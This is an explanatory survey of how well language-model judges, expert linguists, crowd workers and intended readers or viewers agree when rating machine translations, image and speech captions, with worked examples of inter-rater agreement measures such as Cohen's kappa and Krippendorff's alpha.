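GPT-4o is now an old model. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer ones on translation, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three professional linguists independently marked the errors in 600 translations from English into Russian. Two sets of marks served as the reference, and the third showed how well one expert reproduces the marks of others. The study also included assessors, who were native Russian speakers with good English but no formal training in translation.

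The first column of figures is the F1 score for marked errors, the harmonic mean of the share of reference errors a judge found and the share of its own marks that matched a reference error. The third column shows how often a judge picked the better of two translations of the same text, according to the experts' error points.

| Judge | F1 for marked errors | Serious errors found | Better translation picked | Cost per 10,000 translations |
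|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 45.5% | 65.3% | 75.3% | $48,920 |
| One assessor | 42.8% | 55.7% | 68.0% | $6,500 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.7% | 74.7% | 67.0% | $85 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.3% | 72.2% | 65.7% | $345 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.9% | 67.8% | 74.7% | $385 |
| All three models combined | 52.1% | 82.0% | 69.3% | $1,720 |

All three models marked errors about as well as an expert. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the expert at picking the better translation, though with 300 pairs a gap of two or three points means little.

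The prompt mattered a great deal. With an older, widely used prompt, GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of only 31.3%. The better prompt was short and included two worked examples with error marks that several linguists had agreed on. In a test with GPT-5.2, examples from ordinary WMT annotations lowered F1 from 39.3% to 37.0%. So building a good judge may require expert work even before anyone validates it.

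When Gemini 3 Flash received both translations in one prompt, it picked the better one in 73.3% of cases, up from 68.0% when it saw them separately, but it found fewer of the errors. A developer should therefore show the judge both outputs together to rank them, but separately to list their faults.

### Seventy language pairs

Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, researchers at Apple, reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (October 2026). They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Their largest dataset contains long web texts in 70 language pairs, and two professionals marked the errors in each translation using MQM.

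Almaghout and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. By convention, a value below 0.667 is too low even for tentative conclusions. Agreement was well below that for nearly all the language pairs, both between two people and between a person and a model. They question, however, whether the threshold is realistic for such a difficult task.

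The table counts the language pairs in which a model agreed with the human annotators significantly more, or significantly less, than they agreed with each other.

| Judge | More | No clear difference | Less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25 | 38 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25 | 34 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 | 42 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3 | 12 | 55 |

The first two rows are less encouraging than they look, because 20 of Gemini's 25 wins came from the 32 language pairs that don't involve English, where the human annotators agreed least and so set a low standard. On ESA grades from WMT in 2025, Gemini agreed with people better than they agreed with each other in 8 of 44 combinations of language pair and text type, and worse in 20. The other three models did worse than Gemini.

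The models were particularly weak at marking minor errors. On translations from WMT in 2023, two people's marks for minor errors had an F1 of 0.33, while the models' marks had an F1 of 0.12 to 0.17. The gap was smaller for major errors, with 0.45 for the two people and 0.31 to 0.43 for the models. This matters more as translation improves, because good systems increasingly differ only in their minor errors.

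The 2025 WMT task for automatic evaluators also had mixed results. In Almaghout and colleagues' summary, evaluators built on large language models were the best at system level, but scores based on shared words or vector similarity did better at item level. The best automatic evaluators reached an F1 of 9% to 13% at marking the exact characters that contain an error, compared with 47% for human annotators.

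This is far from the expert-level marking that Popov and colleagues report. How the researchers set up the judges probably explains part of the difference. The Apple team used weaker models, turned off step-by-step reasoning in two of them and limited it in a third, and gave no worked examples because examples had not helped in its tests. Popov and colleagues used stronger models and chose their examples carefully. On samples from the same 2023 WMT data, their GPT-5.4 judge had an F1 of 39.2% for English to German and 50.0% for Chinese to English, compared with 35.7% and 42.9% for a second human annotator.

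But their judge did less well on English-to-Italian translations from 2025, where only 11.6% of its marks matched a human annotator's, compared with 20.3% for a second person. The annotators of those texts used ESA and marked far fewer errors, so a thorough judge loses precision even if some of its extra marks are correct. A developer who has validated a judge on one language pair and one set of annotation rules can't assume that it will agree with people when either changes.

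A model can also help find problems in human annotation. For English to Hindi and English to Thai, the two rounds of human annotation agreed about as well as chance or worse, and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed much better with one round than with the other. Almaghout and colleagues suspect a problem in one of the rounds and suggest using models to flag such cases for review.

### Checking a judge with thirteen listeners

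If a judge's reliability varies this much, developers need to check it on their own material, and several recent studies used a small panel to do so. *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (Chandra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) evaluated captions that describe how someone speaks, such as a crisp, high-pitched voice with an American accent. Three models, Qwen3-32B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B, judged the captions without access to the recordings. They graded from 1 to 10 how well each caption matched written data about the background noise and the speaker's gender, accent, pitch, pace and emotion.

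Thirteen people then listened to 100 recordings and chose the better of two captions for each, without seeing the written data. The captions came from 13 models and a set of reference captions. In 85.9% of the 99 pairs where the judges' average grades were not tied, the caption with the higher grade was also the one most listeners chose.

Agreement rose with the gap between the two captions' grades. It was 73.3% (11 of 15) for the 15 pairs with the smallest gaps, not significantly better than guessing, and 93.3% for the 15 pairs with the largest gaps. The developer can therefore rely on the judges when the gap is large and send the near-ties to people. The near-ties were hard for the listeners too, and Chandra and colleagues had deliberately included many of them.

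The overall figure does not show that the judges are better than a listener. Any two listeners agreed on only 67.3% of the pairs, but the judges were compared with the majority of 13 listeners, which is much less erratic than one person and so easier to agree with. A ranking of the 14 sources by the listeners' votes alone had a rank correlation of 0.895 with the judges' ranking.

### Can a model replace one of the raters?

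In 2025, Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed a test that compares a model with individual people on equal terms. As Almaghout and colleagues describe it, the test leaves out one annotator at a time, compares item by item how well the model and the omitted person each agree with the remaining annotators, and checks the result for statistical significance.

In a simplified version, three raters give a caption 4, 4 and 2, and the model gives it 4. If the third rater is left out, the other two average 4. The model matches that average and the third rater is 2 points away, so the model wins. If either of the others is left out, the remaining two average 3, and the model and the omitted rater are each 1 point away, so they tie. Repeating this over many captions shows whether the model agrees with the group at least as well as its members do.

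The example also shows the test's weakness. A careless rater is easy to beat, and if all the raters disagree widely, a model can beat them without being accurate. Calderon and colleagues found that low agreement between people makes the test unreliable, and that whether a model passes depends heavily on the task and the quality the annotators are judging.

The same reasoning applies to *CineMME* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), which used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to grade free-text answers to questions about short film clips from 0 to 10. Grading these answers is similar to grading captions because many different wordings can be correct. Two experts independently graded 110 of the answers. The model's grades had a correlation of 0.758 with the experts' average, slightly above the correlation of 0.752 between the two experts.

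That comparison favours the judge, because averaging two people's grades removes some of their individual noise. Comparing the judge with each expert separately is fairer:

| Compared with | Correlation: other expert | Correlation: judge | Within one point: other expert | Within one point: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.752 | 0.753 | 71.8% | 63.6% |
| Expert 2 | 0.752 | 0.659 | 71.8% | 51.8% |

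The judge's scores correlate with the first expert's as well as the second expert's do, so by this measure the judge could replace the second expert. It is a poorer substitute for the first. The judge also came within one point of each expert less often than the experts came within one point of each other. Correlation can hide this kind of difference because it stays the same if a judge scores every answer two points too low. Such a judge could still rank systems correctly, but its grades would not match the rubric's definitions. With only two experts and 110 answers, some of the difference between the rows could be due to chance.

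### When every judge makes the same mistake

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In the Apple study, about 60% of the translations from English into Egyptian Arabic were actually in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used across the Arab world. The instructions for both people and models were to give zero to a translation in the wrong variety. The human annotators did so consistently, and their agreement was above 0.90. The models gave these translations high grades because they were otherwise accurate, and their agreement with people was below zero.

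Averaging those models would have left the error in place, and a developer who looked only at how well they agreed might have taken the result as confirmation. One speaker of Egyptian Arabic could have found the problem in a few minutes.

Liu and colleagues checked their judge against a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and found a correlation of 0.808 between the two sets of grades. That is higher than the first judge's correlation with either expert, but both judges belong to the Qwen family and may have learned similar tendencies. Both also graded from the same written references without seeing the clips, so a mistake in a reference could distort both sets of grades.

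Models from different companies are a better safeguard. When Popov and colleagues combined the error marks of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, F1 rose to 52.1%, from 48.7% for GPT-5.4 alone. Combining three runs of a single model gave 50.8%, so more of the gain came from combining several attempts than from using different models. Adding two weaker models, Grok-4 and Kimi K2, lowered F1 to 50.3% because they marked too many errors that the experts had not.

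### A judge's own style

Hirano and colleagues' concern that language models favour their own text applies to CapArena, where GPT-4o was both a judge and a contestant. The average bias of 4.4 points covers all the systems, so it doesn't measure how GPT-4o judged its own captions. Human votes placed GPT-4o near the top, so some favouritism would hardly change its rank. However, judges from other developers produced nearly the same ranking, so the overall result does not seem to depend on GPT-4o favouring itself.

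Chandra and colleagues tested for a related weakness by checking whether fluent writing can hide a lack of substance. They had another model write faulty captions for their 434 test recordings, then compared Qwen3-32B's grades for these with its grades for the correct captions. Some faulty captions were long and vivid but contained nothing anyone could check. Others belonged to a different speaker, or made false claims in cautious language such as "may suggest".

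All the faulty types of caption got significantly lower grades for matching the recording's data. Captions from the wrong speaker lost 6.4 points out of 10 on average, and the cautiously worded falsehoods lost 7.5. So Qwen3-32B's grades did not depend only on good prose. But when prompted to grade specifically how much made-up content a caption contained, Qwen3-32B sometimes missed the cautiously worded falsehoods. A developer who relied on that grade alone could prefer a system that words its falsehoods cautiously over one that states them plainly.

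The risk grows when developers also use models to train the system they are testing. In *AVSCap*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a video captioning system on captions written by Gemini 3 Flash. In a second stage, GPT-5 rewarded captions for covering events that link a sound to something visible, such as a hammer falling and the noise it makes. For the final test, GPT-5 split human captions of 1,226 clips into lists of events, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged how many of those events each system's captions covered.

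The new system covered 57.7% of the linked events, compared with 48.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, although Gemini covered more of the purely visual events and more of the sounds. The improvement may be real, since the training targeted this ability and a different model did the final judging. But the training captions deliberately joined sounds to pictures with words such as "as" and "while", so the system may also have learned a wording that makes the link easy for a judge to find. The test counts only the events that a caption covers and doesn't penalise invented ones. A few people watching the clips could check whether the sounds and actions belong together.

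## Whose judgement should count

Every test of an automatic score or a model judge treats some group's judgements as correct. In the studies described so far, the group was made up of professional translators, graduate students, online workers or the researchers themselves. If two groups disagree about which system is better, a score that agrees with one group will do poorly when tested against the other, so the choice of raters can decide the result.

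Some researchers trust professionals because professionals know the most about the work. Others use paid crowd workers, who cost less and are easier to find. Still others argue for the people who will read the text.

### Professionals re-rate a translation contest

In 2020, WMT's organisers ranked the competing translation systems by having people grade translations from 0 to 100. For English to German, the raters were researchers and translators who could see the English source. For Chinese to English, they were crowd workers who compared each output with a human translation and did not see the Chinese. After quality checks, sentences had less than one grade each on average, and the graded documents differed from system to system.

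Freitag and colleagues had professionals judge the same output again, six for each language pair, using MQM. The professionals could see the whole document. The error weights are those given earlier, and the table adds what each mark means:

| Mark | Meaning | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Major error | could confuse or mislead the reader | 5 |
| Minor error | noticeable, but does not mislead | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | affects only how the text looks | 0.1 |
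| Neutral | a matter of taste | 0 |
| Non-translation | too garbled to mark separate errors | 25 |

Severity depends on the effect on the reader, so leaving the comma out of "Let's eat, grandma" is a major error. A sentence's score is the average of three raters' point totals. If one rater marks a major and a minor error, another marks only the major error and the third marks nothing, the score is (5 + 1 + 5 + 0) / 3, or about 3.7.

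The table shows how four sets of ratings ranked the ten English-to-German translations. Two of the sets use the 0-to-6 scale described earlier, which Freitag and colleagues gave to crowd workers and to a separate group of professionals.

| Translation | Original ratings | Crowd workers, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
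| Human paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Tohoku | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| eTranslation | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Tencent | 6 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Huoshan | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Online-B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Online-A | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The original ratings and the MQM ratings put 29 of the 45 possible pairs in the same order, which gives a Kendall's τ of only 0.29. The ranking changed most for the human paraphrase, which linguists produced by rewording an existing translation as much as they could. The original raters placed it last, while both groups of professionals placed it above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues think less expert raters prefer literal translations, which are easier to check.

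For Chinese to English, the correlation between the original ratings and MQM was negative. The original raters, who were crowd workers, put a human translation last of nine, but the professionals gave it 3.62 error points, fewer than the best machine's 5.03. That translation accounts for the negative correlation, since Pearson's r, calculated from the published averages, is about −0.7 for all nine translations but 0.3 for the eight machines alone. The crowd workers failed to recognise a good human translation, perhaps because its wording differed from the one they were comparing it with, but they did not rank the machines backwards.

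Freitag and colleagues also compared the MQM rankings with the automatic scores submitted to WMT that year. For the machine systems, the automatic scores had an average Kendall's τ with the MQM rankings of 0.64 for English to German and 0.44 for Chinese to English. The original human ratings reach about 0.33 and 0.29 when calculated from the published ranks. Almost all the automatic scores agreed with the professionals better than the original raters did. Even chrF, an overlap score that counts shared runs of letters, reached 0.8 for English to German. But when Freitag and colleagues added human translations to the systems being ranked, the automatic scores' averages fell to 0.12 and 0.16, so their advantage doesn't extend to comparing machines with people.

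Lack of skill may not be the main reason for the poor original ratings. When crowd workers graded every sentence on the professionals' 0-to-6 scale, they agreed with MQM on 41 of the 45 English-to-German pairs, far more than the researchers and translators who had supplied the original ratings. Judging every system on the same sentences probably helped. But for Chinese to English, the crowd workers agreed with MQM on only 27 pairs, not much better than chance. The crowd workers' average scores for the best and worst English-to-German translations also differed by only 0.46 points, compared with 1.84 for the professionals.

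### Thirteen translators and more time

Translation systems have improved since 2020, so their remaining errors are harder to find. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) had thirteen professional translators judge 3,976 passages translated from English to Russian for WMT in 2024. The translations came from seven top-rated systems and one human translator. Most of the researchers work at Yandex, which built one of the seven systems.

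The professionals used a new method called RATE. They gave each error a category and a severity from 1 to 5, then graded the passage from 0 to 100 for accuracy and again for fluency. A second group, Yandex's in-house evaluators, used ESA, the same method as the original WMT raters. They were native Russian speakers with good English, but they did not need a translation degree or translation experience.

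| | Original raters | In-house evaluators | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | ESA | ESA | RATE |
| Median time per passage | 34 seconds | 2.46 minutes | 6.31 minutes |
| Errors marked per passage | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Groups of systems, by overall score | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Groups of systems, by error points | 4 | 5 | 8 |

Systems belong to the same group if a statistical test finds no significant difference between them. The original raters' overall scores put seven of the eight translations in one group, whereas the professionals' overall scores separated the eight into seven groups.

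All three sets of overall scores put the same three machines at the bottom, in the same order, but they differed at the top. The original raters and the in-house evaluators both ranked the human translation third. The professionals ranked it first, but only 0.07 points ahead of a machine called Dubformer. The two were nearly tied because the professionals graded Dubformer higher on accuracy, 83.7 to 80.8, and the human translator higher on fluency, 87.1 to 84.1. The choice between them depends on whether accuracy or fluency matters more for the text.

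A rater who marks more errors is not necessarily better, and may just be fussier. Popov, Negodin and colleagues report that the professionals found 90% of the errors the original raters had marked, while the original raters found only 21% of the professionals' errors. The 90% is somewhat inflated, because passages where the original raters marked nothing count as complete overlap. Even so, the original raters seem to have missed a great deal, unless most of the professionals' extra marks were trivial. That seems unlikely, because the professionals marked an average of 1.74 errors per passage at the two highest severities, while the original raters marked only 0.22 major errors.

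### Skill, time or method

The professionals differed from the original raters in training, time and method. Comparing both groups with the in-house evaluators helps separate these effects. The in-house evaluators used the original method, but they marked five times as many errors as the original raters and distinguished six groups of systems instead of two. Professionals using the new method, RATE, improved on the in-house evaluators' results by much less. RATE therefore probably explains only a small part of the overall improvement.

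Time seems more important. The original raters and the in-house evaluators both marked a little over one error per minute, so the in-house evaluators may have found more errors mainly because they spent longer looking. The professionals marked fewer errors per minute, but they also had to choose categories and write comments.

*Beyond Prompts*, a later study of model judges by Popov and colleagues, provides a closer comparison. It tested the models and several groups of people against the two linguists whose error marks served as the reference. The assessors in the table had much the same background as the in-house evaluators but used RATE, as the professionals did.

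| Raters | Share of reference errors found | Share of own marks that match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another professional | 46.8% | 44.3% | 45.5% |
| Assessors who saw two translations together | 39.3% | 47.1% | 42.8% |
| Assessors who saw one translation at a time | 31.8% | 46.4% | 37.7% |
| Original WMT raters | 12.3% | 61.9% | 20.6% |

The original raters found few of the errors, but their marks matched the linguists' more often than another professional's marks did. They seem more likely to have hurried, or to have had a high threshold for marking anything, than to have been unable to recognise errors. Seeing two translations of the same text together raised the assessors' F1 by 5.1 points, more than the 2.7 points that then separated them from a professional.

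Training made more difference to the harder judgements. In the earlier comparison with model judges, the professional did better than the assessors at finding serious errors and picking the better translation.

None of these studies had the same people work both quickly and slowly, or with both methods. Popov, Negodin and colleagues say they could not afford such an experiment. Professionals may take longer partly because they notice more to mark. If so, giving an untrained rater six minutes would not produce the same result. Still, a developer with a limited budget should first give its existing raters more time and show them competing translations together, which costs less than hiring translators. Professionals are worth the price when the systems are close in quality and the errors are subtle.

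### Readers who never see the original

Professional translators judge a translation by comparing it with the source, but most readers can't do that. They care whether it reads well, which careful error marking may not capture.

In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 keen readers of fiction to compare published English translations of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels with machine versions. The machine versions came from a system in which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 translated, reviewed and revised the text. Two people read about 30 pages of each book in both versions, without knowing which was which. At least a day later, they compared the versions again in passages of about 300 words.

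After reading the full excerpts, the readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons, which could easily be chance. For the shorter passages, they preferred it in 522 of 772 comparisons, a statistically significant result. Every automatic score and model judge that Ferstler and colleagues tried favoured the machine translations. A publisher that relied on those measures would have chosen the version its customers liked less.

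The readers tended to prefer whichever version they believed was human. But they identified the machine's version correctly in only 17 of 30 cases, close to guessing, so this preference would have helped both versions about equally and can't explain much of the result.

Readers who don't know the source language can't tell when a smooth sentence says something the author did not write. Their preference shows which translation reads better, but a publisher still needs someone who knows the source language to check that the translation is accurate.

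### Measuring speech captions

Deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers have a similar problem with speech captions on live television, because they rely on the text but often can't check it against the sound. Broadcasters have argued that automatic speech recognition is now as accurate as human captioners. Both they and their opponents cite automatic or expert measures of quality.

The simplest measure is word error rate (WER). It compares the speech captions with a correct transcript and counts the substituted words S, the deleted words D and the inserted words I, relative to the number of words spoken N:

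WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a newsreader says the eight words "the mayor did not approve the new budget". A speech caption that leaves out both uses of "the" has a WER of 2/8, or 25%. One that leaves out only "not" has a WER of 12.5%, although it reverses the meaning.

Two other measures are meant to reflect how serious an error is. ACE2 (Automated Caption Evaluation, second version) uses a language model to estimate how important each affected word is, and combines this with how much the wrong word differs in meaning from the right one. Higher scores are worse. NER (Number, Edition, Recognition) relies on trained evaluators, who grade each error's severity by hand. They look for edits that change what the speaker meant and for misrecognised words, such as "flour" for "flower". Unlike WER and ACE2, NER also covers punctuation and speaker labels. Its scores go up to 100, and 98 or more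 counts as good.

Regulators have already had to choose between such measures. As Arroyo Chavez, Feanny and colleagues (2024) recount in *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television*, Canada set a WER target that live broadcasts could not meet. It withdrew the rule in 2016 and proposed a form of NER, which the United Kingdom also uses. The United States has not adopted a measure.

### What deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers notice

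Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026), in *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, tested all three measures against viewers' ratings. They worked at Gallaudet University in Washington, which serves deaf and hard-of-hearing students. Their 216 participants all used speech captions regularly. Most were deaf or hard of hearing, and 13% described themselves as hearing. The participants graded the speech captions from 1 to 7 over 4,832 viewings of short clips from American television.

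Each of the 70 clips had two sets of speech captions. One was the original broadcast text, probably produced mostly by people, and the other came from a speech recognition system. Participants saw some clips with captions in sync with the sound and others with a realistic delay. The table covers only clips without a delay. The correlations are Pearson's r between each measure and the viewers' average rating of a clip.

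| Measure | Correlation, broadcast | Correlation, machine-made | Average, broadcast | Average, machine-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WER | −0.69 | −0.39 | 33.8% | 17.2% |
| ACE2 | −0.63 | −0.29 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| NER | 0.65 | 0.38 | 95.3 | 94.3 |
| Viewers' rating | – | – | 5.09 | 5.20 |

For the broadcast text, all three measures followed the viewers' opinions fairly well. NER did no better than WER, even though it needs trained evaluators. For the machine-made text, all three followed the viewers' opinions much less closely.

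A correlation tends to be lower when the clips differ less from one another, which could explain part of the drop for WER but not for NER. The machine's WER varied less between clips, but by the usual formula this would only have reduced the correlation from −0.69 to about −0.55. The machine's NER scores varied more than the broadcast ones.

On average, the machine made half as many word errors, but viewers rated the two kinds of speech caption almost equally. A regulator who used WER to compare broadcasters would therefore favour those that used speech recognition, without any clear benefit to viewers. As with captions and translations, a score's bias does not cancel out when the systems being compared are of different kinds.

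None of the three measures counts delay, which bothered viewers a great deal. Broadcast speech captions typically arrived 7 to 12 seconds late, which lowered their average rating from 5.09 to 3.66. A two-second delay lowered the machine's rating from 5.20 to 4.81. Thompson and colleagues conclude that reducing delay would be an easier way to help viewers than improving accuracy.

Hard-of-hearing participants took about two points off delayed broadcast text, considerably more than deaf participants. Hard-of-hearing viewers more often listen while they read, so they notice when the words don't match the sound. A panel of only deaf viewers would underestimate how much delay matters to hard-of-hearing viewers, and an average over both groups would hide the difference.

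### How far viewers can judge accuracy

The earlier study by Arroyo Chavez and colleagues, from the same university, had 54 deaf or hard-of-hearing participants and 17 hearing ones. It removed the delay and showed the speech captions in two styles, scrolling up line by line or appearing in blocks. WER's correlations with viewers' ratings were −0.36 and −0.44 in the two styles, while ACE2's were −0.63 and −0.53. ACE2's stronger correlation did not reappear in the larger study and may have been due to chance, since the earlier study used only 36 clips.

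The 2024 study also shows the limits of viewers' judgement. In its pilot, 22 deaf and hard-of-hearing people watched some clips with professionally prepared speech captions, which the supplier advertised as 99% accurate. They rated these captions only 5.28 out of 7 on average. For two of the four clips, half the viewers reported errors. In the main study, hearing participants complained more than deaf and hard-of-hearing participants about errors in the broadcast text, relative to the professional text.

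Viewers often complained about problems other than wrong words, such as captions that moved too fast, covered a sports score or didn't identify the speaker. These are real faults, and WER doesn't measure any of them. But someone has to compare the captions with the audio to find out whether the words are right.

### What blind readers want from a description

Blind people use written descriptions to learn what is in a picture on a web page. Much captioning research aims to help them, but the people who rate the captions are usually sighted and see the picture without the page around it.

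Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, put each picture into several Wikipedia articles. One photograph shows a park with a gazebo in the centre and a sculpture in front. A careful description of the gazebo is useful in the article on gazebos but little help in the article on sculpture. Sixteen blind and low-vision people rated 68 human-written descriptions, with four people rating each description. Sighted people rated the same descriptions before and after seeing the picture.

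Blind participants' overall grades for a description depended about as much on its relevance to the article as on how well it let them imagine the picture (regression coefficients of 0.44 and 0.42). They also gave higher grades to longer descriptions, whereas length made no difference to sighted people. Popular guidelines recommend keeping descriptions short, so sighted authors may be leaving out details that blind readers want.

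CLIPScore had a correlation of only 0.08 with the blind participants' overall grades. Its average fell from 0.73 to 0.43 when Kreiss and colleagues shuffled the pairs of pictures and descriptions, so it did reflect whether a description fitted a picture, but not which of several fitting descriptions was useful. A version that also took account of the article had a correlation of 0.20, but with 68 descriptions even that is not clearly different from zero.

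The ratings of blind and sighted people were significantly correlated on every question, so sighted raters have some value as substitutes. They are also needed to check that captions are accurate. *CANVAS* (2026), a paper on describing art, cites research by MacLeod and colleagues in which blind people placed too much trust in captions that sounded certain. If only blind readers judged a system, it could score well by confidently describing things that are not there.

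The two groups can share the work. In *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (2025), Kim, An and colleagues first asked six blind or low-vision people to judge descriptions meant to help them walk through a street. The participants wanted a short overview followed by details, with directions and distances in metres or steps. They found general warnings to watch out for cars not very useful.

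Kim and colleagues then turned these wishes into a rubric for 25 sighted raters. Sighted people can't say whether a description would make a blind person less afraid, so they instead judged things they could see, such as whether the directions and distances were correct and whether the description mentioned every hazard. This lets researchers rate thousands of descriptions, but the results depend on how well six people's wishes represent those of other users.

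### Matching raters to questions

| Question | Suitable raters | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Does a translation keep the meaning? | professional translators | the source, the whole document and enough time |
| Which of two clearly different systems is better? | trained non-professionals, or crowd workers after a trial | output from both systems for the same items |
| Is a translation good to read? | its intended readers | passages long enough to judge the style |
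| Does a description fit the picture? | sighted people | the picture |
| Is a description useful to blind readers? | blind and low-vision people | the page on which the picture appears |
| Are the words in speech captions right? | people who can hear the speech | the sound or a checked transcript |
| Can viewers follow the speech captions? | deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers | the delay that they would have at home |

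Many projects need answers to more than one of these questions, and the answers can conflict. Averaging the groups' grades would let a pleasant style make up for a false statement. For street directions, a developer should first have sighted raters reject descriptions with dangerous mistakes, then ask blind users to choose among the rest. For a novel, a small error in meaning may matter less than a dull style, so the publisher could give readers' preferences more weight once a translator has ruled out serious errors.

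## What agreement between raters shows

When several people rate the same captions or translations, researchers often report how much the raters agree. High agreement suggests that another panel with the same training and rubric would give similar grades. Low agreement can mean that the rubric is vague, that the raters are careless or that the question is a matter of taste. Different measures of agreement can give very different numbers for the same grades.

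The simplest measure of agreement between raters is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same grade. It is misleadingly high when the raters use one grade most of the time. Two people who each accept 94 captions out of 100 at random would still agree on about 89.

### Cohen's kappa, worked through

Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this kind of luck. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance:

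κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

To get p_e, one multiplies the two raters' shares for each grade and adds up the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose two raters accept or reject 100 captions from a good system, then another 100 from a batch in which half the captions are bad.

| | Mostly good batch | Mixed batch |
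|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 90 | 46 |
| Both reject | 2 | 46 |
| Only rater A accepts | 4 | 4 |
| Only rater B accepts | 4 | 4 |
| Observed agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Chance agreement | 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |

The raters agree on 92% of the captions in each batch. In the mostly good batch, they would agree on 88.7% by chance, so their agreement is only 3.3 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 11.3. In the mixed batch, they would agree on 50% by chance, so their agreement is 42 points above chance, out of a possible 50.

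The low kappa reflects a real problem. In the mostly good batch, each rater rejects six captions, but they agree on only two of them, so a developer looking for bad captions couldn't rely on either rater's list. In the mixed batch, the raters share 46 of their 50 rejections.

The raters could have been just as careful with the batch that gave the low kappa. Suppose each of them misjudges about 4.2% of captions, good or bad, independently of the other. On average, they would produce the mixed column (kappa 0.84) from a batch with 50 bad captions, and the mostly good column (kappa 0.29) from a batch with two. For the same reason, kappa tends to fall as systems improve and bad outputs become rare.

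Some alternatives to kappa are less affected by the mix of grades. Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S assumes that every grade is equally likely by chance, and gives 0.84 for both batches. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, gives 0.91 for the mostly good batch and 0.84 for the mixed one. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) notes that some researchers with very unbalanced data report AC1 alongside kappa. Publishing the four counts is better still, because readers can then calculate whichever measure they prefer.

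### Near misses on a fixed scale

Cohen's kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as a complete disagreement, just like a 1 and a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses:

weighted κ = 1 − (average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

The penalty is usually the distance between the two grades (linear weights) or the square of that distance (quadratic weights). Suppose one rater gives five captions the grades 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another gives them 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4. They agree exactly on one caption in five, which is what chance would produce, so ordinary kappa is 0. But their grades are never more than one apart, and the average observed penalty is 0.8 with either kind of weight. The penalty expected by chance is 1.6 with linear weights, which gives a weighted kappa of 0.5, and 4 with quadratic weights, which gives 0.8.

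Both forms of kappa are for two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends the unweighted form to larger groups. For each item, it takes the share of rater pairs who chose the same grade. If four raters give a caption 3, 3, 3 and 4, three of the six pairs agree. The average of these shares over all items is the observed agreement, and the overall frequency of each grade determines the chance agreement. Changing the 4 to a 1 would still leave three of the six pairs in agreement. Fleiss' kappa is therefore harsh for a fixed scale, because it treats a one-grade difference as full disagreement.

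Krippendorff's alpha compares how far the raters actually disagree, D_o, with how far they would disagree if they graded at random, D_e. The formula is α = 1 − D_o / D_e. The researcher chooses a distance that suits the scale, and the formula works for any number of raters, even if some grades are missing. With squared distances, alpha for the five captions is 0.82.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in grades that comes from real differences between the items. The rest comes from differences between raters and from random error. The ICC for the five captions is 0.84. With many captions in the same pattern, alpha, the ICC and quadratic kappa would all be 0.8.

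| Measure | Raters | Grades | Copes with missing grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | two | unordered categories | no |
| Weighted kappa | two | ordered | no |
| Fleiss' kappa | three or more, the same number per item | unordered categories | no |
| Krippendorff's alpha | two or more | any kind | yes |
| Intraclass correlation | two or more | numerical | yes |

For a small panel with a fixed scale, alpha with an ordered or squared distance is the safest general choice. The ICC is more useful if the researcher plans to average the grades, because the reliability of the average follows directly from it. The ICC has several versions, and researchers should report which one they used. Some versions count a strict rater's lower grades as disagreement. Others ignore a constant difference between raters, which is safe only if every rater grades every system.

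### From one rater to an average

Most panels average their grades, and an average is more reliable than any one person's judgement. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, complain that researchers nevertheless tend to report only the reliability of single ratings. The Spearman–Brown formula converts one into the other. If r is the reliability of a single rating, the average of k raters has the reliability

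r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

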